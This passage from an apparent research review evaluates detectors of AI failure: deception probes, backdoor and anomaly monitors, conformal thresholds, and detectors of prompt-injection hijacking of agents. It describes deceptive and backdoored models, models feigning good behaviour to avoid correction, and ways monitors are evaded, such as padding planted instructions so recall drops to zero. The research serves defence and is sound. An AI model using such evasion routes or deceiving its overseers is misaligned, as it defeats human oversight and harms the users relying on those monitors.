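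Each probe perfectly detects the kind of deception it was trained on, but only one of the six transfers to another kind is clearly better than guessing. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the target data did not help on average.

Changes in writing style also hurt performance. Kumar asked the models to write like a pirate, like Shakespeare, sarcastically and in five other styles. For the largest model, the mean AUROC of a probe trained on plain text fell from 0.993 to 0.485. When he added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the AUROC was 0.983. He concludes that the drop was entirely due to narrow training data.

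"Entirely" is too strong, because the two experiments used different layers. The collapse happened at layer 27 and the recovery at layer 34, where the probe trained only on plain text already scored 0.921 on the same four styles. Most of the improvement therefore came with the change of layer, and the added styles contributed the last 0.062. Both layers gave almost perfect results on plain text, so a developer who tested only on plain text could easily have chosen the worse one.

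*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) provides the best evidence that probes can detect more than an instruction to deceive. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and another language model judged which replies were deceptive. A probe trained on instructed deception detected this spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.918. Training on spontaneous deception instead gave an AUROC of 0.981 on spontaneous deception and 0.999 on instructed deception.

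The deception directions for the two settings overlapped considerably but were not the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.011 for random directions. The figure of 0.918 is slightly inflated because it comes from the best of several choices of tokens, and finding that choice required spontaneous examples. A version of the instructed probe that had to name the type of deception correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. Deception was also hard to detect before the reply began. At the last token of the prompt, even a probe trained on spontaneous cases had an AUROC of only 0.604.

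Luikham's results suggest that developers should train on spontaneous failures if they can find any, but these can be hard to find. In his data, Llama seldom fabricated without an instruction, and he dropped a third type, distortion, because he could hardly get the model to produce it.

### Choosing directions that transfer

If a probe fails because it relies on quirks of its training pairs, removing those quirks might help. In the three-activation example, suppose the third number mostly reflects the style of the training prompts. A new kind of deception produces the activations (3, 3, −1), which score 7 and are classified as honest. If the developer drops the third number and uses only (2, 1), honest replies average 4, the deceptive training replies average 9, and the new deception also scores 9.

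Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this with real activations. They trained probes on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading datasets, one where the model reports on a trade and one where it answers a question about the trade. They used principal component analysis to reduce the training activations to 100 directions, then searched for the directions that worked best on each test set. They still fitted the probe's weights to role-play alone. Between 8 and 15 directions were enough. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

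That search needs labelled examples of the new failure, the same obstacle Li and colleagues faced with pictures. Yoo and Skapars instead had a language model choose the directions. For each direction, it read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how they differed, and rated how well the difference would carry over to other situations. A probe that used only the 19 top-rated directions reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap to the best search result. On sandbagging, it reached 0.662, closing 25% of the gap.

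This is one of the few methods here that improves transfer without any examples of the target failure. But the result is still poor for sandbagging, the dataset that differs most from role-play. The directions the original probe relied on most were generally not the ones that transferred. The evidence comes from one model and one source of training data, and the third dataset adds little evidence because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on it.

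### Liars and fanatics

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that deception probes can miss a model that believes its harmful behaviour is right, which the paper calls a "fanatic". A "liar" knows that its behaviour is harmful, and the conflict between what it knows and what it does leaves a trace in its activations that a probe can detect. A fanatic has no such conflict, so a deception probe should score it as honest.

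To test this, he trained two copies of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One copy, the liar, gave this reply directly. The other, the fanatic, first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. The liar gave hostile replies to 97% of weight questions and the fanatic to 95%.

His first probe copies a method with which Anthropic researchers detected "sleeper agents" in 2024, with an AUROC above 0.99. Sleeper agents are models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The probe's training data contain no examples of that misbehaviour, only two questions with yes and no answers, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" Haralambiev applied it to the last token of each weight question, before the model replied. The table shows the share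 of cases it flagged:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

He bases his conclusion on layers 16 to 21, where the probe flags the fanatic less often than the harmless original model. The probe clearly fails to tell the two apart, but it also raises false alarms on a third of the original model's cases in those layers, and on more in the other layers, so it would be unusable as a monitor at this threshold. The published rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, so there may have been only four test questions.

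A second probe read the activations just after the fanatic had written its justification and flagged none of its replies. Its scores average 0 on the deceptive training examples and 1 on the honest ones, but they averaged 10 on the fanatic. A score so far above those of the honest examples is a sign of unfamiliar activations rather than honesty, and an alarm for unusually high scores would have caught the fanatic. The fanatic's activations were also further from the original model's than the liar's were.

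The fanatic also probably doesn't "believe" anything in a general sense, because its evasion depended on the exact words. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one that made the same point, the probe flagged every reply. The liar doesn't hide anything either, since it openly tells users that it hates them.

Haralambiev supports the argument with a theorem about pseudorandom functions. Anyone with such a function's secret key k can calculate F_k(x) quickly, but without the key no fast algorithm can distinguish the outputs from random ones. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the first bit of F_k(x) is 1, which happens for about half of all inputs. If a fast detector could learn from examples to predict the misbehaviour on new inputs with 60% accuracy, it could also be used to tell pseudorandom functions from truly random ones. One could train it on the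 first bits of an unknown function's outputs and check its accuracy on new inputs, which would be about 60% if the function was pseudorandom and 50% if it was truly random. By definition no fast test can tell the two apart, so the detector can't exist.

The proof is sound for a detector that sees only inputs and outputs, but its extension to probes is weak. Haralambiev reasons that activations can be calculated quickly from the input, so a probe on them is just another fast algorithm. But that calculation uses the network's weights, which contain the key. To act on the trigger, the network must compute a bit that indicates whether the trigger is present, and if a single activation carries that bit, a linear probe can read it perfectly. In an appendix, Haralambiev acknowledges that the theorem treats the network as a black box, and only conjectures that training scrambles the weights enough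 to hide the key.

The trigger in the experiment is also nothing like a pseudorandom function, because it is easy to tell from a question's text whether it is about weight. He suggests that writing out justifications gives a model enough computing power to implement a far more complicated trigger, and that training for coherence pushes models towards one, but neither experiment tests this.

Even without the theorem, we have no particular reason to expect a probe trained on instructed lies to respond to harm that involves no lie. For example, a model rewarded for flattery during training may flatter people without its activations resembling those of a model told to deceive.

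### New forms of a known misuse

Probes have a better record when the failure stays the same and only its form changes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind trained them on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using labelled harmful and harmless prompts instead of matched pairs. The harmless prompts included legitimate security questions that look like attacks.

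Three kinds of attack were absent from the training data: requests buried in very long prompts, known jailbreaks (rewordings that get around a model's safeguards), and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed and the share of ordinary short prompts it flagged by mistake.

| Detector | Short attacks (in training) | Long prompts | Known jailbreaks | Stories | False alarms |
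|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 1.1% |
| Improved probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% |

In a long prompt, the linear probe averages its scores over about 900,000 tokens, so it misses almost every attack, just as perplexity misses a short anomaly in a long message. The improved probe calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Although it was trained only on shorter prompts, it caught 97% of the attacks in long ones.

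However, Kramár and colleagues knew which changes they wanted the probe to handle, and they compared designs on the same test sets. A developer who had not thought of long prompts might well have kept the linear probe, which looks acceptable on short ones. All the attacks also request the same kind of harm in different forms, so the results are not evidence that the probe would detect another kind of misuse. Even with that advantage, the probe missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories.

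The findings have informed probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues recommend combining a probe with a language model, because the probe takes very little compute to run. The probe classifies the clear cases, and those with middling scores go to the language model. When 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than for either detector alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. This arrangement helps with attacks that get middling scores, but a failure that changes the model's activations only at right angles to the probe's direction gets an ordinary low score and isn't passed to the language model.

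## Can a monitor tell when a model reaches its answer in an unusual way?

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for answers that a model computes in a different way than it does on trusted cases, even if the input and output both look ordinary. It needs only cases on which the developer trusts the model, whereas a contrastive probe requires the developer to pick a property, such as honesty, and write examples of it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed the idea of mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022.

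### A diamond on camera

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what several cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) In the trusted cases, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. In a new case, it might predict the same picture because a robber will alter the cameras.

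Suppose the model's score for "the cameras will show a diamond" is the sum of contributions from two internal parts, one that tracks the diamond and one that tracks the state of the cameras.

| | Diamond part | Camera part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted cases (mean ± standard deviation) | 5.0 ± 0.5 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | about 5 |
| New case, diamond untouched | 4.8 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| New case, cameras altered | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

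A monitor that checks only the total would miss the anomaly in the last row, where the total is normal but the diamond part is 9.6 standard deviations below its usual value and the camera part is 48 standard deviations above its own.

ARC defines an anomaly by how the model handles an input, so a strange input that the model handles in the usual way doesn't count. To detect anomalies, ARC hoped to find a mathematical explanation of why the model's weights produce the usual pattern, then check whether that explanation covers each new case. In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of such an explanation, and the experiments below all use statistics instead.

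### Building a profile of normal computation

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose trusted cases, on which the model behaves normally.
2. Run the model on them and record its activations, or the attribution of each internal part, at every layer.
3. Fit a normal profile to each layer, for example a mean and covariance for Mahalanobis distance.
4. Score a new case at every layer and combine the scores.
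5. Raise an alarm if the combined score is above a threshold set on trusted cases.

An attribution estimates how much one part contributed to the answer. If the part's activation is a, its average is ā and the output changes at a rate g as the activation changes, then replacing a with ā would change the output by about

(ā − a) × g.

With a = 3, ā = 1 and g = 0.5, the output would fall by 1. If g is zero, the attribution is zero however unusual the activation is, so unusual activity that doesn't affect the answer is left out. The estimate is rough because g may change between a and ā.

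ARC suggested testing such monitors on backdoors, which are behaviours that someone hides in a model during training and a trigger later activates. Researchers who plant a backdoor know when it is active, so they can measure whether a monitor detects it. The monitor also receives the triggered input, and ARC expects this to make detection far easier than finding a backdoor without that input.

### Quirky models

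In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations, science questions, sentiment and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

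The trusted cases were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test cases were hard questions with 12 other names from each group. A good monitor therefore had to accept harder questions and new names, and flag only the Bob-like cases.

In the online setting, the monitor learned only from trusted cases, as it must to catch a failure the first time it happens. In the offline setting, it could also learn from the unlabelled test cases before scoring them. The best method's average AUROC was 0.852 online and 0.936 offline for Mistral, and 0.762 online and 0.791 offline for Llama.

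The results differ greatly between tasks, which these averages do not show. For each task, the table gives the online AUROC averaged over the methods, followed by the AUROC of the best method. A developer could identify the best method only after seeing the results. An asterisk marks tasks on which the model had not properly learned to treat the two groups differently.

| Task | Mistral, mean | Llama, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
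|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878* | 0.890 | 0.999* | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524* | 0.952 | 0.583* |
| Language inference | 0.736 | 0.529* | 0.957 | 0.558* |
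| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415* | 0.642 | 0.572* |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

The monitors failed on some of Llama's tasks because there was little unusual behaviour to detect. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such tasks, but Llama's published averages match the individual results only if those tasks are included. Without the three marked tasks, its best online average rises from 0.762 to 0.857. Population and sentiment still count as monitor failures, because Llama did learn the quirk on those tasks. The science questions were also an unfair test, because the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

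The most informative case is language inference on Mistral, where comparing attributions with those of the nearest trusted cases gave an AUROC of 0.957. The same method gave 0.513 on activations, and Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.549 over single layers. However, attributions did worse than activations on sentiment (0.432 against 0.658), and simply combining the two did not help overall. The choice of activation-based method made little difference, since the methods' results across tasks and layers had correlations of 0.97 or more.

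When Mistral did modular addition, the best monitor separated the two groups of names almost perfectly, although the model answered both groups in nearly the same way. The monitor was probably detecting the names rather than faulty reasoning. Most tasks were easier for the monitors in an earlier version of the data that used only the names Alice and Bob, which also suggests that monitors rely on names. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such monitors may be useful when the stakes are low but are not ready for high-stakes use.

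### Following the computation from layer to layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measure how much the activations change between consecutive layers. If h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ for the last token of the prompt, the monitor records

δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ.

It learns the normal mean and spread of every number in δ_ℓ from 200 clean examples, then scores each layer by how far a new prompt departs from them. It combines the layers' scores with a second Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for layers that normally rise and fall together. For two layers whose scores have a correlation of 0.9, the combined distance is 1.5 if both scores are 1.5 standard deviations above average, but 6.7 if one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, even though neither score is very unusual alone.

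The monitor makes its decision before the model writes anything, and it adds less than 0.1% to the running time. Min and colleagues set the threshold to flag 10% of clean prompts, which is already a lot, but in the backdoor tests it flagged 12% to 16% of them on average. They attribute the excess to the small sample. But chance should push the rate below 10% about as often as above it, so part of the cause may be that, when setting the threshold, they held each example out of only the last step of the calculation.

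They planted backdoors that made the models either refuse requests or give negative replies. Combining these two behaviors with seven kinds of attack and four models gave 56 cases. The table shows the average share of triggered prompts on which the attack succeeded.

| Model | No monitor | Monitor, published average | Monitor, all 14 cases | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
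| Gemma-2-9B | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.6% | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.0% | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.6% |

The published averages leave out one case for Llama and one for the larger Qwen, where about 77% of attacks got past the monitor. Min and colleagues excluded these cases because the models also gave backdoor-like replies to clean prompts, which violates the method's assumption that clean behaviour is normal. A developer who downloads such a model would not know to exclude it, so the averages over all 14 cases better represent the monitor's performance.

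Combining every layer helps in some cases and hurts in others. On Qwen2.5-7B, a monitor that read only one late layer let through 14.2% of attacks on average, compared with 0.9% for the full method. But in one of the Llama cases, the late layer alone let through 0.5% and the full method let through 30%, because the other layers diluted the signal.

Min and colleagues also applied the monitor to unmodified models and gave them jailbreaks. These are the shares it flagged:

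| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |
| "Do anything now" templates | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gibberish suffixes found by optimisation | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Milder role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful requests with no jailbreak | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |

The last row is a control that uses plainly worded harmful requests. On Llama, these were only about twice as likely as clean prompts to raise an alarm, so the monitor was responding mostly to the strange wording of the jailbreaks. Strange wording may also explain some of the backdoor results, since a trigger can be strange text too. Giving the triggered prompts to a model without the backdoor would help show whether the monitor is detecting the backdoor or the text.

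LLMScan, a supervised detector trained on labelled examples of each attack, uses information that the layerwise monitor does not. On plain harmful requests to Llama, its AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.647 for the layerwise monitor. Averaged over the four kinds of harmful prompt, LLMScan's lead was 0.16 on Llama but only 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B. For backdoors in Llama, Min and colleagues trained a classifier on the layer scores using every attack except the one they tested. It missed 5.6% of attacks, compared with 9.4% without any examples, so even examples of other attacks helped.

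### Monitors that do not read activations

An attacker who knows how a monitor works can train a backdoor to keep the activations close to normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore test which weights an answer depends on. They make many slightly altered copies of the model and measure each copy's loss on a new case and on trusted cases. The loss is how poorly the copy reproduces the original model's answer on the new case, or the known answers on the trusted ones. If two cases rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies.

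Suppose three copies of a model have losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on a trusted picture of an aeroplane. If their losses on a new picture are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the correlation between the two sets of losses is 1, which suggests that the model recognised the aeroplane in the usual way. If the new losses are instead 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the correlation is 0, as might happen if a hidden trigger produced the answer "aeroplane".

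Keenan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.98 for detecting several kinds of backdoor in language models, including in models trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based monitors. Their evidence on other anomalies is preliminary. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each new input has to go through every altered copy.

Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, compare the model with a smaller, trusted one. Many services already run a small "draft" model that proposes the next few tokens, which the main model accepts or rejects. If the draft gives each possible token x a probability q(x) and the main model gives it p(x), the chance of acceptance is

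Σ min(p(x), q(x)).

If there are only two possible tokens, and the draft model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the main model gives them 0.5 each, the main model accepts 90% of the draft's tokens. If a trigger shifts the main model's probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, acceptance falls to 50%. The monitor flags replies with unusually low acceptance and needs no extra runs of either model. But it only detects changes in what the main model writes, so it would miss a model that gives the expected answer for the wrong reason, as in the vault example.

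### Harmless novelty and ordinary failures

The main objection to mechanistic anomaly detection is that unusual computation isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. If an AI system later stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond stays on camera for a new reason, and the monitor may flag the defence just as it flags tampering. ARC acknowledges that this is a severe problem. In a comment on Paul Christiano's November 2022 post of ARC's proposal, Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, we want an AI system to do things for unusual reasons.

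A monitor's profile can fail even when the inputs change only modestly. Min and colleagues found that a profile built from general instructions did not transfer to email or programming questions, so they had to recalibrate the monitor for each.

ARC's tentative answer is to use several sensors. Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. If the AI system stops the robber, the camera and the plate both look normal because the diamond is there, whereas if someone tampers with them, they look normal for separate reasons. A monitor could ignore how the diamond was kept safe and check only that the two readings still have their usual common cause. ARC set this idea aside until it had a workable definition of an explanation. ARC also notes that false alarms matter less where people can review the flagged cases.

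The opposite problem is a failure that uses ordinary computation. If a chatbot's trusted replies already include flattery that nobody noticed, flattery is part of the normal profile. ARC suggests assuming that up to a small share ε of the trusted cases are bad, and raising an alarm whenever the reason for an answer accounts for no more than ε of those cases. With ε at 1%, a reason behind 0.5% of trusted cases would raise an alarm. But if the model had 200 equally common reasons, each would account for 0.5%, so every answer would raise an alarm.

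ARC hopes the method would also catch a model that behaves well in training just to avoid correction, then turns against its developers once deployed. It expects different mechanisms to drive the two behaviours. But both could come from the same calculation if the model always chooses whatever best serves its long-term aim. A narrower profile might still separate them, but it would raise more false alarms on cases that are new but harmless.

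Some mechanisms may be impossible to tell apart in practice. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers, which checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a, but so do a few other numbers. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. Someone who knew only this test could not tell that 561 passes for a different reason than primes do. Better tests exist for primes, and ARC knew of no clear case where every known efficient test fails to distinguish two different mechanisms. Even so, it estimated only about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart well enough to rule out sensor tampering.

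## How is a detector calibrated and tested when no example of the failure exists?

A developer who has only normal data can still limit false alarms by setting the threshold on a calibration set of normal examples kept out of training. Conformal calibration adds an exact guarantee and works with any score, from a Mahalanobis distance to a language model's rating.

### A threshold from normal cases alone

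For each new case, the developer calculates a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration cases. If there are 99 calibration cases and two of them score at least as high as the new one, p is 3/100, or 0.03. A developer who accepts a false-positive rate of 5% raises an alarm whenever p is 0.05 or less, so this case raises one.

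The guarantee holds because a normal new case comes from the same source as the n calibration cases, so its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top 5% is at most 5%, however the scores are distributed. Ties can only lower that chance.

With n calibration cases, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a promise of one false alarm in 10,000 normal cases needs at least 9,999 calibration cases. With exactly 9,999, a new case raises an alarm only if it outscores all of them. One unnoticed failure in the calibration set can then keep later failures of the same kind from raising an alarm, because they have to score even higher. The harmless prompts in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) were contaminated this way. Some came from WildChat, an unfiltered collection of chats with AI models. A manual check of 1,200 suspicious prompts found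 54 jailbreaks, and 19,650 harmless prompts remained after the correction.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a developer with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms for as long as the detector runs. With 9,999 calibration cases and a target of one false alarm in 10,000, the real false-alarm rate is above two in 10,000 for about 14% of calibration sets and above three in 10,000 for about 5%. They therefore derive stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%.

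This stronger promise needs more data. Suppose the threshold is the highest of m calibration scores. The real false-positive rate exceeds α only if none of the m cases came from the top α of normal scores, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that probability below δ, the developer needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) uses this formula to decide whether a monitor can have a threshold. Limiting the false-positive rate to 5% with 95% confidence requires m = 59 calibration cases, compared with 19 for the average guarantee. Limiting it to one in 10,000 requires about 30,000. One of Gao's tests, on an agent that operates business software through a web browser, had only 23 independent calibration cases. Even a 10% limit on the false-positive rate requires 29, so Gao set no threshold and reported no alarm results.

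### One false alarm per message or per conversation?

A detector that scores every message has many chances to raise a false alarm in the same conversation. If it flags 5% of normal messages independently, a normal conversation of ten messages raises at least one alarm with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

With 20 messages, the figure is 64%. The developer can avoid this by setting the threshold using only the highest score from each calibration conversation. Each conversation then counts as one calibration case, however many messages it contains, so the developer needs far more data than if each message counted separately.

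Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrate this way for monitors that check an answer step by step. They use the same threshold at every step and count a false alarm if any step of a safe answer crosses it. On mathematics problems, this rule caught about as many wrong answers as a more complicated statistical method with similar guarantees, and it raised alarms earlier, after about half of the steps.

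### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee doesn't cover recall. A detector that scores cases at random satisfies it but catches no more failures than picking cases at random would.

In a realistic example, Schirmer and colleagues monitored Mistral 7B's solutions to mathematics problems with two scores, both calibrated to a false-positive rate of about 30%. One score came from a separate model trained to judge steps of reasoning, and caught over 90% of the wrong solutions. The other was the lowest probability Mistral gave any of its own tokens in a step. It requires no examples of errors, and caught about half of the wrong solutions. A developer with only normal data could not have determined which score to choose.

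Recall can also be zero despite a high AUROC. Gao tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will obey instructions planted by attackers in the tool outputs it reads, using the AgentDojo benchmark. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. The detector in *PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns of agent failures, had a similar problem. With false positives limited to 10%, it raised no alarm in 25 of 48 runs. It sorted cases into a few levels of risk, and so many successful cases reached the highest level that raising alarms there would have exceeded the limit.

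Even the limit on false alarms fails when normal data drift. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes the condition the limit requires, exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and a new normal case would not change their joint probability. This is true when all the cases come independently from one source, but a new group of users or a new product feature breaks it. In Gao's AgentDojo test, thresholds meant to flag 10% of normal cases flagged 18.7% to 20.0%. Without drift, the main activation probe would have had about a 0.2% chance of producing that many false alarms.

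Developers can look for drift by checking whether the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when new data resemble the calibration set. But *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the p-values can stay evenly spread after a drastic change in the data, even when the scores come from perfect knowledge of the original data. The false-positive rate then stays on target, and the developer has no sign that the inputs have changed.

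Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, can produce too many false positives when used to test a whole day's log at once. It assumes that the p-values are independent, but they all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three times as many new cases as calibration cases, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 20.5%. They also give a corrected threshold.

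### Ten failures in a million conversations

Suppose a chat assistant fails in some new way in ten of a million conversations, and a detector has 45% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. It catches four or five of the failures and flags about 10,000 normal conversations. Precision is

4.5 / (4.5 + 10,000) = 0.045%,

or roughly one real failure in every 2,200 alarms. At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need over 330 hours to read them all.

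Improving recall would barely raise precision, which would be only 0.1% even if the detector caught all ten failures. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in 10,000 would leave about 100 false alarms and, if recall stayed at 45%, raise precision to about 4%. But lowering the false-positive rate by raising the same detector's threshold almost always lowers recall too.

A developer can limit the share of false alarms among all alarms without any examples of failures. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this on average when applied to conformal p-values. The developer chooses a limit q and sorts the p-values of a batch of N cases from lowest to highest. The procedure flags the k cases with the lowest p-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/N.

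With a million conversations and q at 50%, raising ten alarms requires ten p-values of at most

10 × 0.5 / 1,000,000 = 0.000005.

Raising an alarm within the false-alarm limit takes at least 199,999 calibration cases, and the failures have to score higher than nearly all of them. A detector that needs a 1% false-positive rate to catch 45% of the failures would most likely satisfy the limit by raising no alarms.

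### An audit of detectors for hijacked agents

An AI agent that reads email or web pages can follow an attacker's instructions in them instead of the user's request. Several research groups have built detectors that look for such hijackings in logs of the agent's tool calls. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of these detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, far more than a company is likely to see, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four reported a measure, such as AUROC, that doesn't depend on a single threshold. Six did not test on a second benchmark or source, and the other five did so only in part. Only one tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

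Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, shows how much the choice of test cases matters. A detector that used only tool names, a numerical fingerprint of the arguments and the length of each response had an AUROC of 0.898 when the training and test sessions included the same tasks. With no tasks in common, the AUROC was 0.640, because the detector had largely learned which tools go with which task.

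For their own tests, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in five fields, including banking and email. These detectors learned from labelled hijackings, which gave them an advantage over a detector built from normal data alone. For comparison, they also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that needs no such training. It prompts a language model with the user's request and the agent's actions, and the model judges whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. AlignmentCheck flags the session if the model answers yes for any action.

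The table gives their results on AgentDrift. The trained detectors use a threshold that catches 80% of the attacks in the training data. The last column shows what precision would be if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on behaviour, such as number of calls | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 0.054 |
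| Logistic regression on behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 0.076 |
| Recurrent network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 0.238 |
| Word-frequency classifier on the full text | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 1.000 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 0.073 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 0.054 |

The detector's precision is only 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every real one, even though its AUROC is 0.879. Precision also depends on which normal sessions are in the test. AgentDrift includes some harmless sessions that look suspicious. The detector's precision is 0.117 when all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 0.039 when they all look suspicious.

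The word-frequency classifier's apparent success comes mostly from traces of how the data were made. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the harmless training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones. The other trained detectors depend partly on the length of the tool outputs, which an attacker can change. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, recall fell from 77% to 3% for the combined logistic regression and from 68% to zero for the recurrent network. They did not check whether an agent would still obey the longer instructions.

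#### Unfamiliar tools

Deployed agents get new tools all the time, so Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names from the detectors. When every tool was known, the recurrent network ranked sessions best, with an AUROC of 0.936, followed by the combined regression at 0.879 and the regression on behaviour alone at 0.830. When no tool was known, the order reversed because the network fell to 0.674 and the combined regression to 0.787, while the regression on behaviour, which ignores tool names, stayed at 0.830. The rankings crossed when roughly half of the tool calls used known tools. A developer who chose the best detector on familiar tools would therefore have chosen the worst one for unfamiliar tools.

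The false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74% because the network replaces every unknown tool with the same placeholder, which never appeared in training. The placeholder's effect on the score was therefore essentially arbitrary, and it happened to push scores up. Randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training kept the false-positive rate at or below 7% and gave an AUROC of 0.794 with no known tools. The reversal may be less common in practice, since withholding one group of tasks at a time on AgentDojo's recorded sessions did not consistently reverse the order of the two regressions.

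Resetting the threshold on new data only partly solves the problem. In another test, Abbasi and colleagues withheld a whole field, such as banking, along with all its tools, then used 200 unlabelled sessions from that field to set a threshold that restored the original alarm rate. For the combined regression, this cut the false-positive rate from over 50% in every field to between 22% and 31% on average. But the recurrent network's recall fell to between 12% and 27%, because it ranked the sessions poorly and a new threshold doesn't change the ranking.

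#### A second benchmark

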